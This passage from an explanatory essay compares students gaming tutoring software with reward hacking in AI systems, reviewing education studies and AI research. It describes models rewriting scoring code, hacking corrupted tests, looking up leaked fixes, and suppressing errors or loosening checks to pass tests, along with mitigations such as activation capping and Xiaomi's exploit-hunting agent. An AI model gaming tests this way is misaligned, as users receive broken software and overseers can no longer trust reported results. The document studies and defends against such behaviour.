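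The detector flagged a lot of gaming on menu problems, which came late in the original version. Stronger students reached these problems sooner and did more of them, so they were flagged more often. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how much more or less each student gamed than expected, given the problem format, the student's pre-test score and the amount of practice so far.

| Experiment | Students | Correlation of learning gain with detected gaming | Correlation after adjusting for context |
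|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 | 129 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Spring 2020 | 222 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Autumn 2021 | 99 | −0.29 | −0.36 |

The adjusted correlations are all statistically significant. The 2019 result deserves some scepticism, because Huang and colleagues treated a negative correlation with learning as a sign that their measure was valid, and kept adding factors until they got a convincing one. The 2020 and 2021 results are better evidence, because they apply the same factors to new students. They suggest that students who game more than their classmates in the same situation tend to learn less, although two of the three correlations are weak.

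More recently, Baker and his co-authors examined three studies of a digital learning game in which female students tended to learn more than male students. Male students gamed the system more, which statistically accounted for at least part of the gap in learning. But the analysis would give a similar result if some other difference, such as interest in the game, affected both gaming and learning.

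Students who game an unfamiliar step probably miss most of what it could have taught them. It is much less clear how far gaming explains the low post-test scores of students who game often. To find out, researchers would need to change how much randomly chosen students game, without changing anything else that affects learning, and compare their test scores with other students' scores.

### What students say while they game

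Test scores and click records can't show what a student is thinking. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had ten university students talk through their reasoning while using a chemistry tutor. The tutor teaches stoichiometry, which involves calculating quantities of substances by converting between units such as grams and moles. If a student was silent for more than five seconds, a researcher prompted them to keep talking.

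The researchers divided the tutor's log into 117 segments of eight actions each and judged that 39 involved gaming. They also sorted what the students said into four categories: processing information, planning, carrying out a step and noticing an error.

Students said more while gaming, averaging 105 words per segment compared with 74 otherwise, which suggests they had not disengaged. They also processed information in 46% of gaming segments and 24% of the others. Planning was less common during gaming, occurring in 21% of gaming segments and 27% of the others.

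One student read out a hint about where to put the molecular weight, 32.04 grams, and whether it belonged in the numerator. He then said, "I'll just put 3204 here." He was paying attention to the tutor, but he used the hint to find something to enter instead of working out the conversion. Zhang and colleagues interpret gaming as a poor form of self-regulated learning, the process by which students direct their own effort towards a goal. On this view, the student was managing his work, but his goal was to get past the step.

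This is plausible, but the word counts are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Segments in which students were gaming averaged 42% more words, but the difference fell to 18% after the researchers adjusted for how much each student usually talked. Much of the original gap came from talkative students gaming more. Some of the extra words may also have been hints read aloud, which the researchers counted as processing information.

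The planning result is even more fragile. The percentages mean that students planned in about 8 of the 39 gaming segments and 21 of the 78 others. If they had planned equally often in both, we would expect planning in about ten or eleven gaming segments, so the finding rests on a difference of two or three segments. The paper reports an odds ratio of 0.55, meaning that the odds of planning were 45% lower during gaming, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.55. An interval that narrow can't be right with so few segments. A simple calculation from the raw counts gives an odds ratio of 0.70 and an interval from roughly 0.3 to 1.8, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The interval would probably be wider if it accounted for the segments coming from only ten people.

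The setting was also unusual because the participants were paid volunteers, nearly all undergraduates, who had studied the topic before and had a researcher listening to them. Baker has warned that students may game for different reasons in a laboratory than in a classroom, and younger students in class may not think the same way as these volunteers. Zhang and colleagues also didn't examine whether the students who gamed learned less.

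Ten students are enough to show that a person can think hard while gaming, but too few to show how often this happens or whether gaming generally reduces planning. If hard thinking during gaming is common, a tutor that only tells students to pay attention won't solve the problem for some of them, because they are already concentrating on getting their answers accepted.

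## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A student who concentrates on getting answers accepted appears to be raising the proxy at the expense of the goal, as a reward-hacking AI system does. AI researchers have defined this pattern precisely enough to test whether a tutor fits it. The tutor fits easily, but so would almost any measure a school uses. It is less clear that students who game the tutor are trying to raise its numbers.

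### When a proxy is hackable

By their own account, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. One policy for a student might be to work through every step, and another to click through the hints. Each policy π earns an average total reward J₁(π) under the true objective and J₂(π) under the proxy. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some pair, π and π′, for which

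J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy but lowers the true objective. The proxy is unhackable if no switch between policies does this.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is still unhackable, because it never gives a house with fewer clean rooms a higher score than one with more. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

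Now take two invented students who each spend a 40-minute lesson in a tutor. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Student's policy | Problems finished | Points gained on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Working through every step | 10 | 20 |
| Clicking to the bottom-out hint | 40 | 4 |

A student who switches from working through problems to clicking through them finishes four times as many but scores 16 points lower on the test. Problem completion is therefore a hackable proxy for test performance.

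The mastery estimate would rank these two students correctly, since a Cognitive Tutor counts asking for a hint first as an error. But whether a measure is hackable depends on which policies are available. Suppose a third student studies the hints on every step before answering and gains 12 points, while a fourth guesses on two-option menus and gains 2. The third student would never reach the mastery threshold. With the parameters in the earlier worked example, the fourth would reach it within ten steps about half the time, so the mastery estimate is hackable too.

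Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is very hard to avoid. Suppose students have only three policies to choose from each day: careful work (10 problems, 20 points), copying (10 problems, 8 points) and doing nothing (0 problems, 0 points). Problem completion gives the same score to careful work and copying, but it never ranks two policies in the wrong order. If students can mix policies, one who works carefully on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth averages 9 problems and 18 points a day. A student who copies every day finishes more problems than that but learns less, so the proxy has become hackable.

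The general result covers all policies that choose actions probabilistically. Among these, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. But if the set of policies is finite, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must limit the available policies or how hard the system optimises, unless they stop optimising a reward altogether.

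The theorem makes the comparison between tutors and AI correct but not very informative, because no practical measure of learning ranks every possible way of studying exactly as learning itself would. Grades, attendance and exam scores are therefore all hackable too. The definition also counts reversals that nobody would worry about. A student who ignores the tutor and learns about scatterplots from a good book finishes no problems but does well on the test, and that alone makes problem completion hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

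*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to a teacher's concerns. It takes a base policy, which describes ordinary behaviour, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, and a driving policy counts as reward hacking if it produces worse results than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

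In a tutor, the natural base policy is the way most students work, and gamers have to be compared with students who started with the same level of knowledge. In the 2004 classroom study, the frequent gamers improved slightly more than the class as a whole, so gaming would look harmless if they weren't compared with students who had similar pre-test scores.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Hackability describes what could go wrong but not how it happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal. The paper calls the person who chooses the measure the regulator, who in the case of a tutor is the designer.

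Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus random error, the highest measurements tend to include errors that raised them. Suppose students' true skill and the error in a test follow bell curves of equal width. Students who score 20 points above the mean then have true skill only 10 points above the mean, on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for the noise. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing makes this kind of correction through its guess and slip parameters. Some students will still cross the mastery threshold by luck, but this also happens to honest students, and it doesn't explain why anyone would click through hints.

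Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which people observed its relationship with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Suppose careful students finish 8 to 12 problems in a lesson. The link between problems finished and learning within that range is little evidence of how much a student who clicks through 40 has learned. Extremal Goodhart describes this invented case well, but much real gaming is less conspicuous. A student who games only the two hardest steps in a lesson may finish an ordinary number of problems.

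Causal Goodhart results from the regulator's own interventions. The simplest form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher who wants better results changes the grades. A tutor designer could make a similar mistake by responding to low completion rates with more generous hints. More students would finish, but completion would be a weaker sign of learning. Causal Goodhart describes some decisions by designers and schools, but not a student's choice to game the tutor.

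Adversarial Goodhart, which involves a second party with different goals, fits gaming best. Manheim and Garrabrant include in it the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In general, the regulator rewards a measure, adding to the agent's existing goals, and the agent finds a way to raise it that the regulator overlooked. A tutor gives credit for accepted answers, which the designer expects to come from skill, and the student discovers that the hint button also provides them.

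The AI examples are harder to classify, because a robot arm trained from scratch has no earlier goals for an incentive to change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left adversarial effects out of its predictions on the grounds that the models it studied were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy. That judgement no longer holds for leading models, some of which METR found rewriting the code that scored them.

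The amount of damage can differ too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by very large amounts, with frequent extreme differences favouring the strong version.

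Gaming a step looks more like the weak version. The student learns almost nothing from it but probably doesn't forget anything either, so the loss is what they could have learned in that time. The Qwen model that Khalifa and colleagues trained did worse, because its real success at the number puzzle collapsed as its reward rose.

### Do gamers want a higher score?

The cobra breeders wanted as many rewards as they could get, but a student may only want to be done. If the teacher assigns ten problems, the clicking student in the earlier example can finish them in 10 minutes and gain about 1 point on the test, while the careful student takes 40 minutes and gains 20. A student who wanted to maximise the proxy would use the other 30 minutes to click through 30 more problems. A student who wanted to finish with the least effort would stop at ten.

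This second student doesn't fit the formal definition of hacking. Skalse and colleagues require the proxy to rise as the true objective falls, but both students finished ten problems, so their proxy scores are equal. The second student still learned 19 points less. The boat in the racing game, by contrast, had no quota, so it kept circling and collecting reward.

Researchers have some indirect evidence about what students who game tutors want. Baker's group had suspected since 2004 that these were students with what education researchers call performance goals, meaning that they cared more about doing well than about learning. A second hypothesis was that students gamed out of anxiety, because they believed they couldn't succeed otherwise. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) tested both ideas with 102 middle-school students in six classes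 near Pittsburgh.

Before using the scatterplot tutor for two class periods, the students answered a questionnaire about their goals, their anxiety and how much they liked computers and the tutor. One question asked which kind of problems they would choose if they had more control. The options included problems that were "pretty easy, so I'll do well" and problems they would learn a lot from, even if it meant not looking so smart. The researchers classed students as having performance goals if they gave performance-oriented answers to both questions about goals. A detector then estimated how much each student gamed the tutor and whether the gaming was harmful.

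| Questionnaire measure | Correlation with harmful gaming |
|---|---|
| Performance goals | 0.00 |
| Anxiety about using computers | −0.02 |
| Anxiety about using the tutor | −0.04 |
| Liking computers | −0.19 |
| Liking the tutor | −0.20 |

Neither hypothesis held up. Students with performance goals gamed no more than other students, and their median response time was about half a second longer. They also seemed to make fewer errors, although that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The two effects cancelled out, so these students completed about as many steps as the others (159 against 155) and did about as well on the post-test.

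Their behaviour makes sense if the score they cared about was the mastery estimate. Errors and hint requests lower it, so a student who wants the skill bars to rise has good reason to be careful. Baker and colleagues had expected performance-oriented students to compete over days or weeks by finishing more problems than their classmates, which earlier classroom research had documented. They suggest, similarly, that the students may instead have focused on succeeding from one minute to the next. If so, the students trying hardest to raise a proxy chose one that gaming would have lowered.

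The students who gamed tended to dislike computers and the tutor. Baker and colleagues offer three possible reasons. These students may doubt that a computer can give useful help, so gaming seems their only option when they get stuck. They may feel that if the computer doesn't care how much they learn, they needn't care either. Or they may be refusing to work with a machine they dislike, in a way the teacher won't notice. A student with any of these motives could be indifferent to the tutor's score.

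This is modest evidence against the idea that students who game are maximising the proxy. With 102 students, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.19 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the correlations for dislike. The two dislike correlations only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05 and 0.04), and the researchers tested several other relationships. Two questions also give only limited information about a student's goals. A more direct test would be to offer credit for extra problems and see whether the students who game continue past the required number.

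"Minimising effort" may not be quite right either. The university students who thought aloud for Zhang and colleagues seem to have kept working while gaming, and saved effort only by planning less before they acted. The study measured how often one type of thinking followed another, on a scale where larger numbers mean more frequent transitions. Students moved straight from reading a hint or feedback to entering something more often during gaming (0.19) than otherwise (0.08), and they moved from a plan to an action less often (0.04 during gaming, 0.09 otherwise).

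### How a student differs from a trained model

During training, reward drives changes to a model's internal parameters, so a hack that earns reward strengthens the model's tendency to hack. A student may also get into the habit of using a trick that earns credit, but the student arrives with other goals, such as pleasing a parent or finishing before lunch, that the tutor can't replace.

The change in a model can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The 2004 and 2005 classroom studies tested students only before and after a short lesson, so they couldn't show whether anything similar happens as students get used to a tutor.

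Students also often know what the designer wants. Those who stopped gaming when told to and resumed once the teacher walked away had understood the request. A simulated robot arm that flips a Lego block has no such understanding, because its reward depends only on the block's height.

This difference is less clear in language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The study gave it programming problems with corrupted tests, which a correct program would fail and only a hack could pass. In some transcripts, the model's reasoning ruled out a workaround, and the model submitted an honest program that failed the tests. In others, it used a hack. The model could evidently produce reasoning that distinguished a hack from an honest solution.

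Instructions also worked well on this model, which hacked 27% of the corrupted problems by default but only 2% when the researchers added a list of principles against reward hacking to its prompt. The principles stayed in the prompt throughout, as if a teacher were always beside the student, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the model is more obedient than students are. Meek and colleagues expect such prompts to become less reliable over long tasks, as the system condenses earlier text or several agents receive conflicting instructions.

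The stoichiometry tutor that Zhang and colleagues used requires students to complete every step before they can advance, so a student who can't do a step can't submit an honest failure and move on. The model in the experiment could, and it did so on many of the problems.

A student who games a tutor bears most of the loss, because they later lack the skill the tutor was meant to teach. When a coding model rewrites a test to make it pass, the loss falls on the user, who ends up with software that doesn't work. A student who skips a thirteenth practice step on a familiar skill may have made a reasonable choice about their own time, so a designer needs a reason to overrule it, while a developer needs no such reason to stop a model from faking its test results.

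Training a model to acquire a skill is closer to tutoring than the Lego example is. The developer wants the model to get better at arithmetic puzzles, and a model that learns to rewrite the test doesn't get better at them. But the developer can discard the failed version and train another from the same starting point, while a teacher can't undo a lesson and try a different one on the same student. This is why education researchers need comparison groups.

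Developers can also intervene directly on a model's internal states. Meek and colleagues did this with activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. They began with transcripts in which another model had labelled passages as committing to a hack or declining one. From the average activations in each kind of passage, they calculated a direction, v, that pointed from declining towards hacking. As the model worked on new problems, they measured how far its current activations, h, extended in that direction. If this value, p, exceeded a threshold, τ, they subtracted the excess:

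new h = h − max(0, p − τ)v

The formula changes nothing below the threshold. This technique, called activation capping, cut hacking to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability on the original, uncorrupted problems. Another method worked best. The researchers trained a direction to make honest completions more likely and added it at every step of the model's reasoning. Hacking fell to 0%, and the share of ordinary problems solved rose from 75% to 82%.

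Meek and colleagues tested the method on only one model, mainly on one set of programming tasks, and relied on another model's labels, which did not always match human labels. Pushing the model along the direction also affected more than hacking, since characters in the short stories it wrote lied more often. Even so, teachers can do nothing like this to a student. Tutor designers have to change the software, the incentives or the student's mind by ordinary means.

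### Other explanations of gaming

Education researchers have mostly explained gaming through students' psychology. Baker recalls that a senior colleague quit his thesis committee, objecting to his plan to start from a phenomenon and look for its causes. The colleague argued that something as complex as gaming must have many causes. Baker kept to his plan but thinks later evidence has proved the colleague right on that point. Baker, Corbett and colleagues likewise link gaming to various motivations, attitudes and emotional states in a project description, *Baker Choices in LE Space*.

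One explanation for gaming is disengagement. *The Ebb and Flow of Student Engagement* treats quitting and procrastination as failures of self-regulation, in which students turn from a useful but unappealing task to something they would rather do. It looks for similar signs within students' work, and gaming could be one. This explanation fits the finding about students who dislike the tutor, but it fits less well with the think-aloud results or with the 2004 finding that frequent gamers spent about as much time off task as students whom the observers never saw gaming.

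Gaming may also be a form of poor help-seeking, in which students haven't learned when to ask for a hint or how to use one. In 2004, Aleven and colleagues published a model of help-seeking that included two gaming behaviours alongside other mistakes in using help. This explanation fits hint abuse particularly well and gives designers something to teach. But students who resume gaming behind the teacher's back may know how to use a hint properly and prefer not to.

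Baker and his co-authors have also called gaming "self-regulated non-learning", an idea the think-aloud study took up. Zhang and colleagues add that gaming can be a sensible response to a deadline or a badly designed system, even if it is a poor way to learn. This psychological explanation is the closest to specification gaming because it involves competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but it leaves open where that goal came from.

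Economists would look at the incentives. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how pay affects a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Stronger rewards for the measurable tasks can draw effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better with weak incentives, or none. They gave the example of paying teachers by test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect what the tests leave out.

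With the ten assigned problems, for example, the careful student and the clicking student both earn full credit, so the size of the credit doesn't affect which approach a student chooses. The choice depends on whether the student values 19 extra points on the test more than 30 minutes of free time and less mental effort. Doubling the credit for finished problems might persuade an idle student to start, but it wouldn't persuade a clicking student to work carefully, which credit for the later test could do.

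The incentives may come from institutions as well as the tutor. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) argues that once institutions govern by a measure, the measure becomes part of the system it was supposed to describe, and gives education as an example. A teacher who has to report completed sections may be less inclined to ask how a student completed them.

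Of the explanations for gaming, incentives need the least adjustment to apply to AI systems, and they don't assume that anything is wrong with the student. But students in the same class usually face the same rules, and most of them don't game much. To explain why some game more than others, an economist would have to say that those students value the learning less or find the work more unpleasant. That explanation again depends on students' attitudes, such as the dislike of computers and the tutor that Baker and colleagues found.

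These explanations imply different results when a designer removes a shortcut. A student who weighs time and effort should work honestly once gaming takes longer than solving the problem. A student who doesn't know how to use help will still be stuck and will have fewer ways to get past the problem. A student who games to avoid working with a computer they dislike will probably look for another shortcut.

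## Blocking or slowing the shortcut

In most early attempts to stop gaming, designers tried to make it slower or impossible. They kept the same proxies but restricted the help that students were misusing for everyone, including students who had never abused a hint.

### Four restrictions on help

One restriction is a two-second delay between hint levels, intended to stop students from clicking rapidly through the hints to get the answer. But the last hint still gives the answer. With five hints, the four delays add only eight seconds, so waiting through them without reading the hints may still be quicker than solving the step.

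A tutor can also force help on a student who makes more than three errors on a step. This interrupts a long run of guesses in a number field. It does nothing on a menu with four options, because a student who tries each option once makes at most three errors. It also lets students get help by making four quick errors. Under first-action scoring, only the first of those errors can lower the mastery estimate.

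Another option is to make students spend a minimum time on a problem before they can get help. This blocks immediate hint requests, but students can guess while they wait. The wait could also hold up students who need help. Under a model of good help-seeking by Aleven and colleagues, a student who has no idea what to do should ask for help at once, as Li, Zou and colleagues point out in *A Multi-Pronged Redesign to Reduce Gaming the System*.

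A minimum time also misses students who wait and then skip the explanation. Aleven and Koedinger found that students using a geometry tutor tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint, then focused on the most specific hints and ignored the earlier ones.

The most drastic restriction is to remove the bottom-out hint, as some high-school Cognitive Tutors did. Students can then no longer finish a step by abusing hints, but they can still guess.

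None of these restrictions changes what counts as finishing a step, so a student who only wants to finish still has a reason to look for another shortcut.

### A ten-second wait in the Calculus Tutor

By 2005, Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools had a delay before the bottom-out hint. Murray and VanLehn said they knew of no research on whether such delays reduced help requests or improved learning, so they ran an experiment, reported in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* (2005).

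The experiment used the Calculus Tutor, which gave proactive help, meaning help the student had not asked for. The tutor could offer it whenever a student selected an unfinished step or made an error. It did so on about half of these occasions, chosen at random, and picked a random message from the relevant ones.

The 60 students were new to the material. They studied a printed tutorial for about 45 minutes, took a 28-question pre-test, solved five multi-step problems in the tutor and took an equivalent post-test. Murray and VanLehn discouraged 27 of them, chosen at random, from using help. They asked these students not to request help unless they really needed it, warned them of a "substantial delay", and made them wait ten seconds whenever they asked. The other 33 received no such instructions and got help immediately.

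The discouraged students asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others. Murray and VanLehn tested the request, the warning and the delay only together, so it is hard to know how much of this drop of about two-thirds was due to the delay. Even 22.8 delays would have added up to less than four minutes over the whole session, so the request and the warning may have mattered as much as the wait.

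Overall, the two groups' learning gains did not differ significantly. Among the 28 students who scored below the median on the pre-test, 14 in each group, the discouraged students gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.099) when each student's gain was divided by the room they had to improve. Murray and VanLehn suggest that stronger students already used help sensibly, so discouraging them changed little, while weaker students were more likely to keep asking until the tutor gave the answer away.

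This explanation is plausible, but it rests on 14 students in each group. A near-significant difference among the weaker students also doesn't show that the restriction helped them more than it helped the stronger ones. Showing that would require comparing the two effects directly.

Across both groups, students who requested less help did better on the post-test. Pre-test scores alone explained 41% of the variation in post-test scores, and adding the number of help requests raised this to 61%. Students who found the problems harder probably asked for help more often, so this doesn't show that asking for help made them learn less.

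The experiment is a weak test of that question. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the drop in requests should have raised post-test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations if the link between requests and scores were entirely causal. An experiment with 60 students could easily miss an effect that small. The restriction clearly reduced requests, but its effect on learning remains uncertain.

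### Do students switch to another exploit?

Murray and VanLehn saw "a few instances" of a new kind of help abuse. Some students repeatedly selected and cancelled a step until the tutor offered proactive help. This avoided the ten-second delay, which applied only to requested help. Each selection had a 50% chance of triggering help, so a student would need two selections on average, although the randomly chosen message might not contain the answer.

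This looks like displacement, in which students move from a blocked exploit to another. Murray and VanLehn say only that the restriction may have caused it. They don't report how many students used the trick, or whether any of them were in the group that could get hints without waiting. To establish displacement, researchers would need to show that the trick was more common when hints were slow, and preferably that the same students had abused hints before.

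Later papers describe the finding much more confidently. In 2008, Baker and colleagues wrote that gaming students had "discovered new strategies for gaming that worked despite the system redesigns", citing only Murray and VanLehn. Li and colleagues say that Murray and VanLehn found the delay "simply led students to find an alternate strategy", but they leave out the large drop in requests. LearnLab's *Closing the Loop*, a page about one of Baker's later projects, says more cautiously that delays appear to lead to new strategies, but cites the same experiment.

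In 2006, Baker's group described students getting around a two-second delay by making repeated errors. This doesn't match the Calculus Tutor experiment, where the delay was ten seconds. Murray and VanLehn mention deliberate errors only to say that selecting and cancelling a step resembles making frivolous errors to trigger help. The 2006 description may come from a separate observation, but the group's 2008 paper doesn't cite one. The published evidence that hint delays shift students to other forms of gaming therefore seems to rest largely on those few instances.

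A later redesign of Kupei, a Chinese learning platform for grades 4 to 9 used in after-school centres, better illustrates what can happen when a system has two known exploits. Some pupils entered random answers in one practice set after another until questions repeated. By then they could remember the answers or look them up in their problem history. Others opened a practice set, quit halfway to find the answers elsewhere, and returned within ten minutes to enter them.

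Li and colleagues, three of whom worked for the company behind Kupei, decided against removing the problem history because many pupils used it to review their work, including with instructors. They also expected pupils to switch to the quitting trick or write the answers down. Instead, they limited pupils to 15 problems on a topic per day, followed by a 36-hour pause. They also warned pupils before the last practice set of the day and required those who answered too quickly and did poorly to review the material in a video or notes.

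The researchers compared the 15 days before the change with the 15 days after it, using records from 343 pupils in maths and 345 in English.

| Exploit and subject | Average frequency before | Average frequency after |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting to find answers, maths | 0.085 | 0.031 |
| Quitting to find answers, English | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Memorising answers, maths | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Memorising answers, English | 0.166 | 0.132 |

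Quitting fell significantly in both subjects. Memorising did not, but it didn't rise either, so there is no sign that pupils replaced quitting with memorising. Pupils could still have used a third trick that nobody was looking for, and 15 days may be too short for a new one to spread.

It is also hard to tell how much the redesign improved pupils' work, because Li and colleagues had no comparison group and no separate test of learning. In maths, accuracy on the second practice set rose from 59.3% to 66.6%, and pupils spent about 37 seconds longer on each question. But accuracy on the first set rose by nearly as much, from 60.3% to 66.0%, even though pupils were still well short of the daily limit and spent slightly less time per question. The limit may have made some pupils more careful from the start, or the topics may have been easier in the second period.

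Students could also switch between gaming and off-task behavior. In *Modeling and Understanding Students' Off-Task Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Baker warned that if a tutor made a loud noise whenever a student seemed to be off task, the student might learn to type any answer every 20 seconds to keep it quiet. His data give some reason to take this prediction seriously. Students who gamed harmfully and students who went off task had similar attitudes, such as a dislike of computers and mathematics, yet across 429 students, those who did more of one tended to do slightly less of the other (correlation of −0.14).

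Baker suggests that gaming the tutor and going off task may be different responses to the same motivation. If so, blocking gaming could lead some students to stop working and talk to their friends instead. These students would request fewer hints, so the block would look successful if it were judged only by the number of hint requests.

### What restrictions cost other students

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2008 that preventing gaming had made help less useful for students who didn't game. They cited the 2004 classroom study, but it didn't compare tutors with and without restrictions. Better evidence comes from *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a randomised trial with 779 students in nine schools.

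The students worked through 218 algebra problems in ASSISTments over nine half-hour sessions. About half had immediate help. They could see whether each answer was right, try again as often as they liked and request three hints. The first hint gave the first step, the second showed a similar problem already solved, and the last gave the full solution. The other students could submit only one answer to each problem, and saw their results and the hints after finishing the problem set.

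This delay prevented both hint abuse and systematic guessing during the problem set. But a student who only wanted to finish could still type anything and move on, because the tutor accepted one answer per problem, right or wrong.

The researchers wanted to know whether students who tended to game did better without immediate help. Students in the delayed group had no hints to abuse, so the researchers couldn't detect their gaming directly. They first ran a detector on the records of students with immediate help to estimate how much each one tended to game. They then used pre-trial data, such as test scores and attitudes to maths, to estimate how likely students in the delayed group would have been to game if given immediate help.

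| Estimated tendency to game | Effect of immediate help on post-test score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.18 |
| Second quarter | 0.09 |
| Third quarter | 0.03 |
| Highest quarter | −0.02 |

The students least likely to game lost the most when help was delayed, and those most likely to game gained almost nothing. Vanacore and colleagues estimate a 93% probability that the benefit of immediate help shrinks as the tendency to game rises. They suggest that frequent gamers may benefit from delayed help, but an average gain of 0.02 standard deviations would be hard to notice in a classroom.

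Students with a stronger tendency to game also learned less in the delayed group, where they couldn't abuse hints. This fits the earlier suggestion that gaming is partly a symptom of how a student approaches the tutor.

The trial doesn't show what would happen if a designer removed only the bottom-out hint. The delayed group also lost immediate feedback and the chance to correct mistakes, either of which could explain the harm to students who rarely game. Removing the hint would also take a worked example away from students who use it well. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) used the timing of students' actions to identify when they seemed to reason about the answer or explain it to themselves, and this indicator correlated highly with learning gains.

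Delays may also discourage students who should ask for more help. Roll and colleagues list "Making an error is better than asking for a hint" among the mistaken beliefs that lead students to use help badly. A ten-second wait for a hint, with no wait after an error, gives students some reason to believe this.

Vanacore and colleagues suggest switching off immediate help only for students a detector has flagged, though they warn that this could frustrate those students. Other designers kept help available and responded to detected gaming with warnings or with Scooter, an animated dog that reacted to how students worked.

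### Closing leaks in AI training environments

AI developers also try to remove shortcuts before a model can learn to use them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes how the company's researchers did this for programming tasks. Many of the tasks came from real repairs to public software. The model received a bug description and the program as it was before the repair, and earned reward if its changes passed a set of tests.

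The original fixes were public, so the model could sometimes look them up. One task involved a bug in pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. The model installed a newer version, in which the developers had already fixed the bug, and read the code. It could then submit a correct answer without working it out, like a student who copies a bottom-out hint.

The researchers removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and cached data that could reveal a solution. They cut off each project's version history just before the repair and blocked access to the wider network. They also told the model not to retrieve existing solutions, combining an obstacle with a request as Murray and VanLehn did.

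Next, they had a separate "hack agent" search the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. It found many that they had not seen in training. When they fixed these and ran the agent again, it found more, so they repeated the process until it could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

The researchers also screened the tasks for bad tests. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and an auditing agent judged whether each solution did what the task asked. The tests might be too lenient if they passed a solution the auditor judged wrong, or too strict if they failed one it approved. For tasks with a known repair, the researchers ran the tests eight times to check that the results were stable.

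During the final training runs, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts for both models. Xiaomi trained on about 25,000 attempts at each step, so if the percentage covers all of them, each step could still have included nearly 500 confirmed hacks, plus any that the monitoring missed.

The 2% rate comes from runs that combined the cleaned environments with two other measures, so it doesn't show how much difference any one of them made. Before this training, Xiaomi had trained the models on examples in which MiMo recognised and corrected its own attempts to hack. During the final runs, a grader checked for solutions that depended on leaked answers and cut their reward to zero.

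During screening, the hack agent kept finding new exploits after each round of fixes. This is stronger evidence that closing known exploits can leave others open than the few instances in the Calculus Tutor. But it isn't quite displacement, because the researchers had told the hack agent to look for exploits, while the model in training was supposed to be fixing bugs. Xiaomi kept auditing that model's attempts in case it found shortcuts the hack agent had missed, but the 2% figure doesn't separate new exploits from old ones.

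Cleaning the environment also doesn't prevent poor solutions that don't rely on a leaked answer. In a separate comparison, Xiaomi trained one of the models with and without a grader that compared the quality of different solutions. Without the grader, the model increasingly tried to pass tests by suppressing errors, loosening checks on data or changing settings just for the evaluation.

A tutor designer has a harder choice about what to remove, because the bottom-out hint is there to help students who are stuck. Deleting a patch left in by accident takes nothing away from a model that is supposed to work out the repair itself. The closest equivalent to the hint in Xiaomi's environments is probably network access, since programmers often look things up, and a model trained without it gets no practice at doing so properly.

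Tutor designers could still borrow the idea of the hack agent. Before giving a new version to a class, they could ask testers, or a program that simulates a student, to finish the problems without using the skill being taught. A tester who knew that the Calculus Tutor sometimes offered help when a student selected a step might well have tried selecting the step twice.

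## Detecting gaming and responding to it

A tutor that responded only to students who game would spare the others a delay, but it would first have to identify who is gaming. Researchers do this with detectors, which are one kind of monitor. A monitor is a program that inspects behaviour and flags suspected gaming or, in AI training, suspected reward hacking.

### From clicks to a judgement

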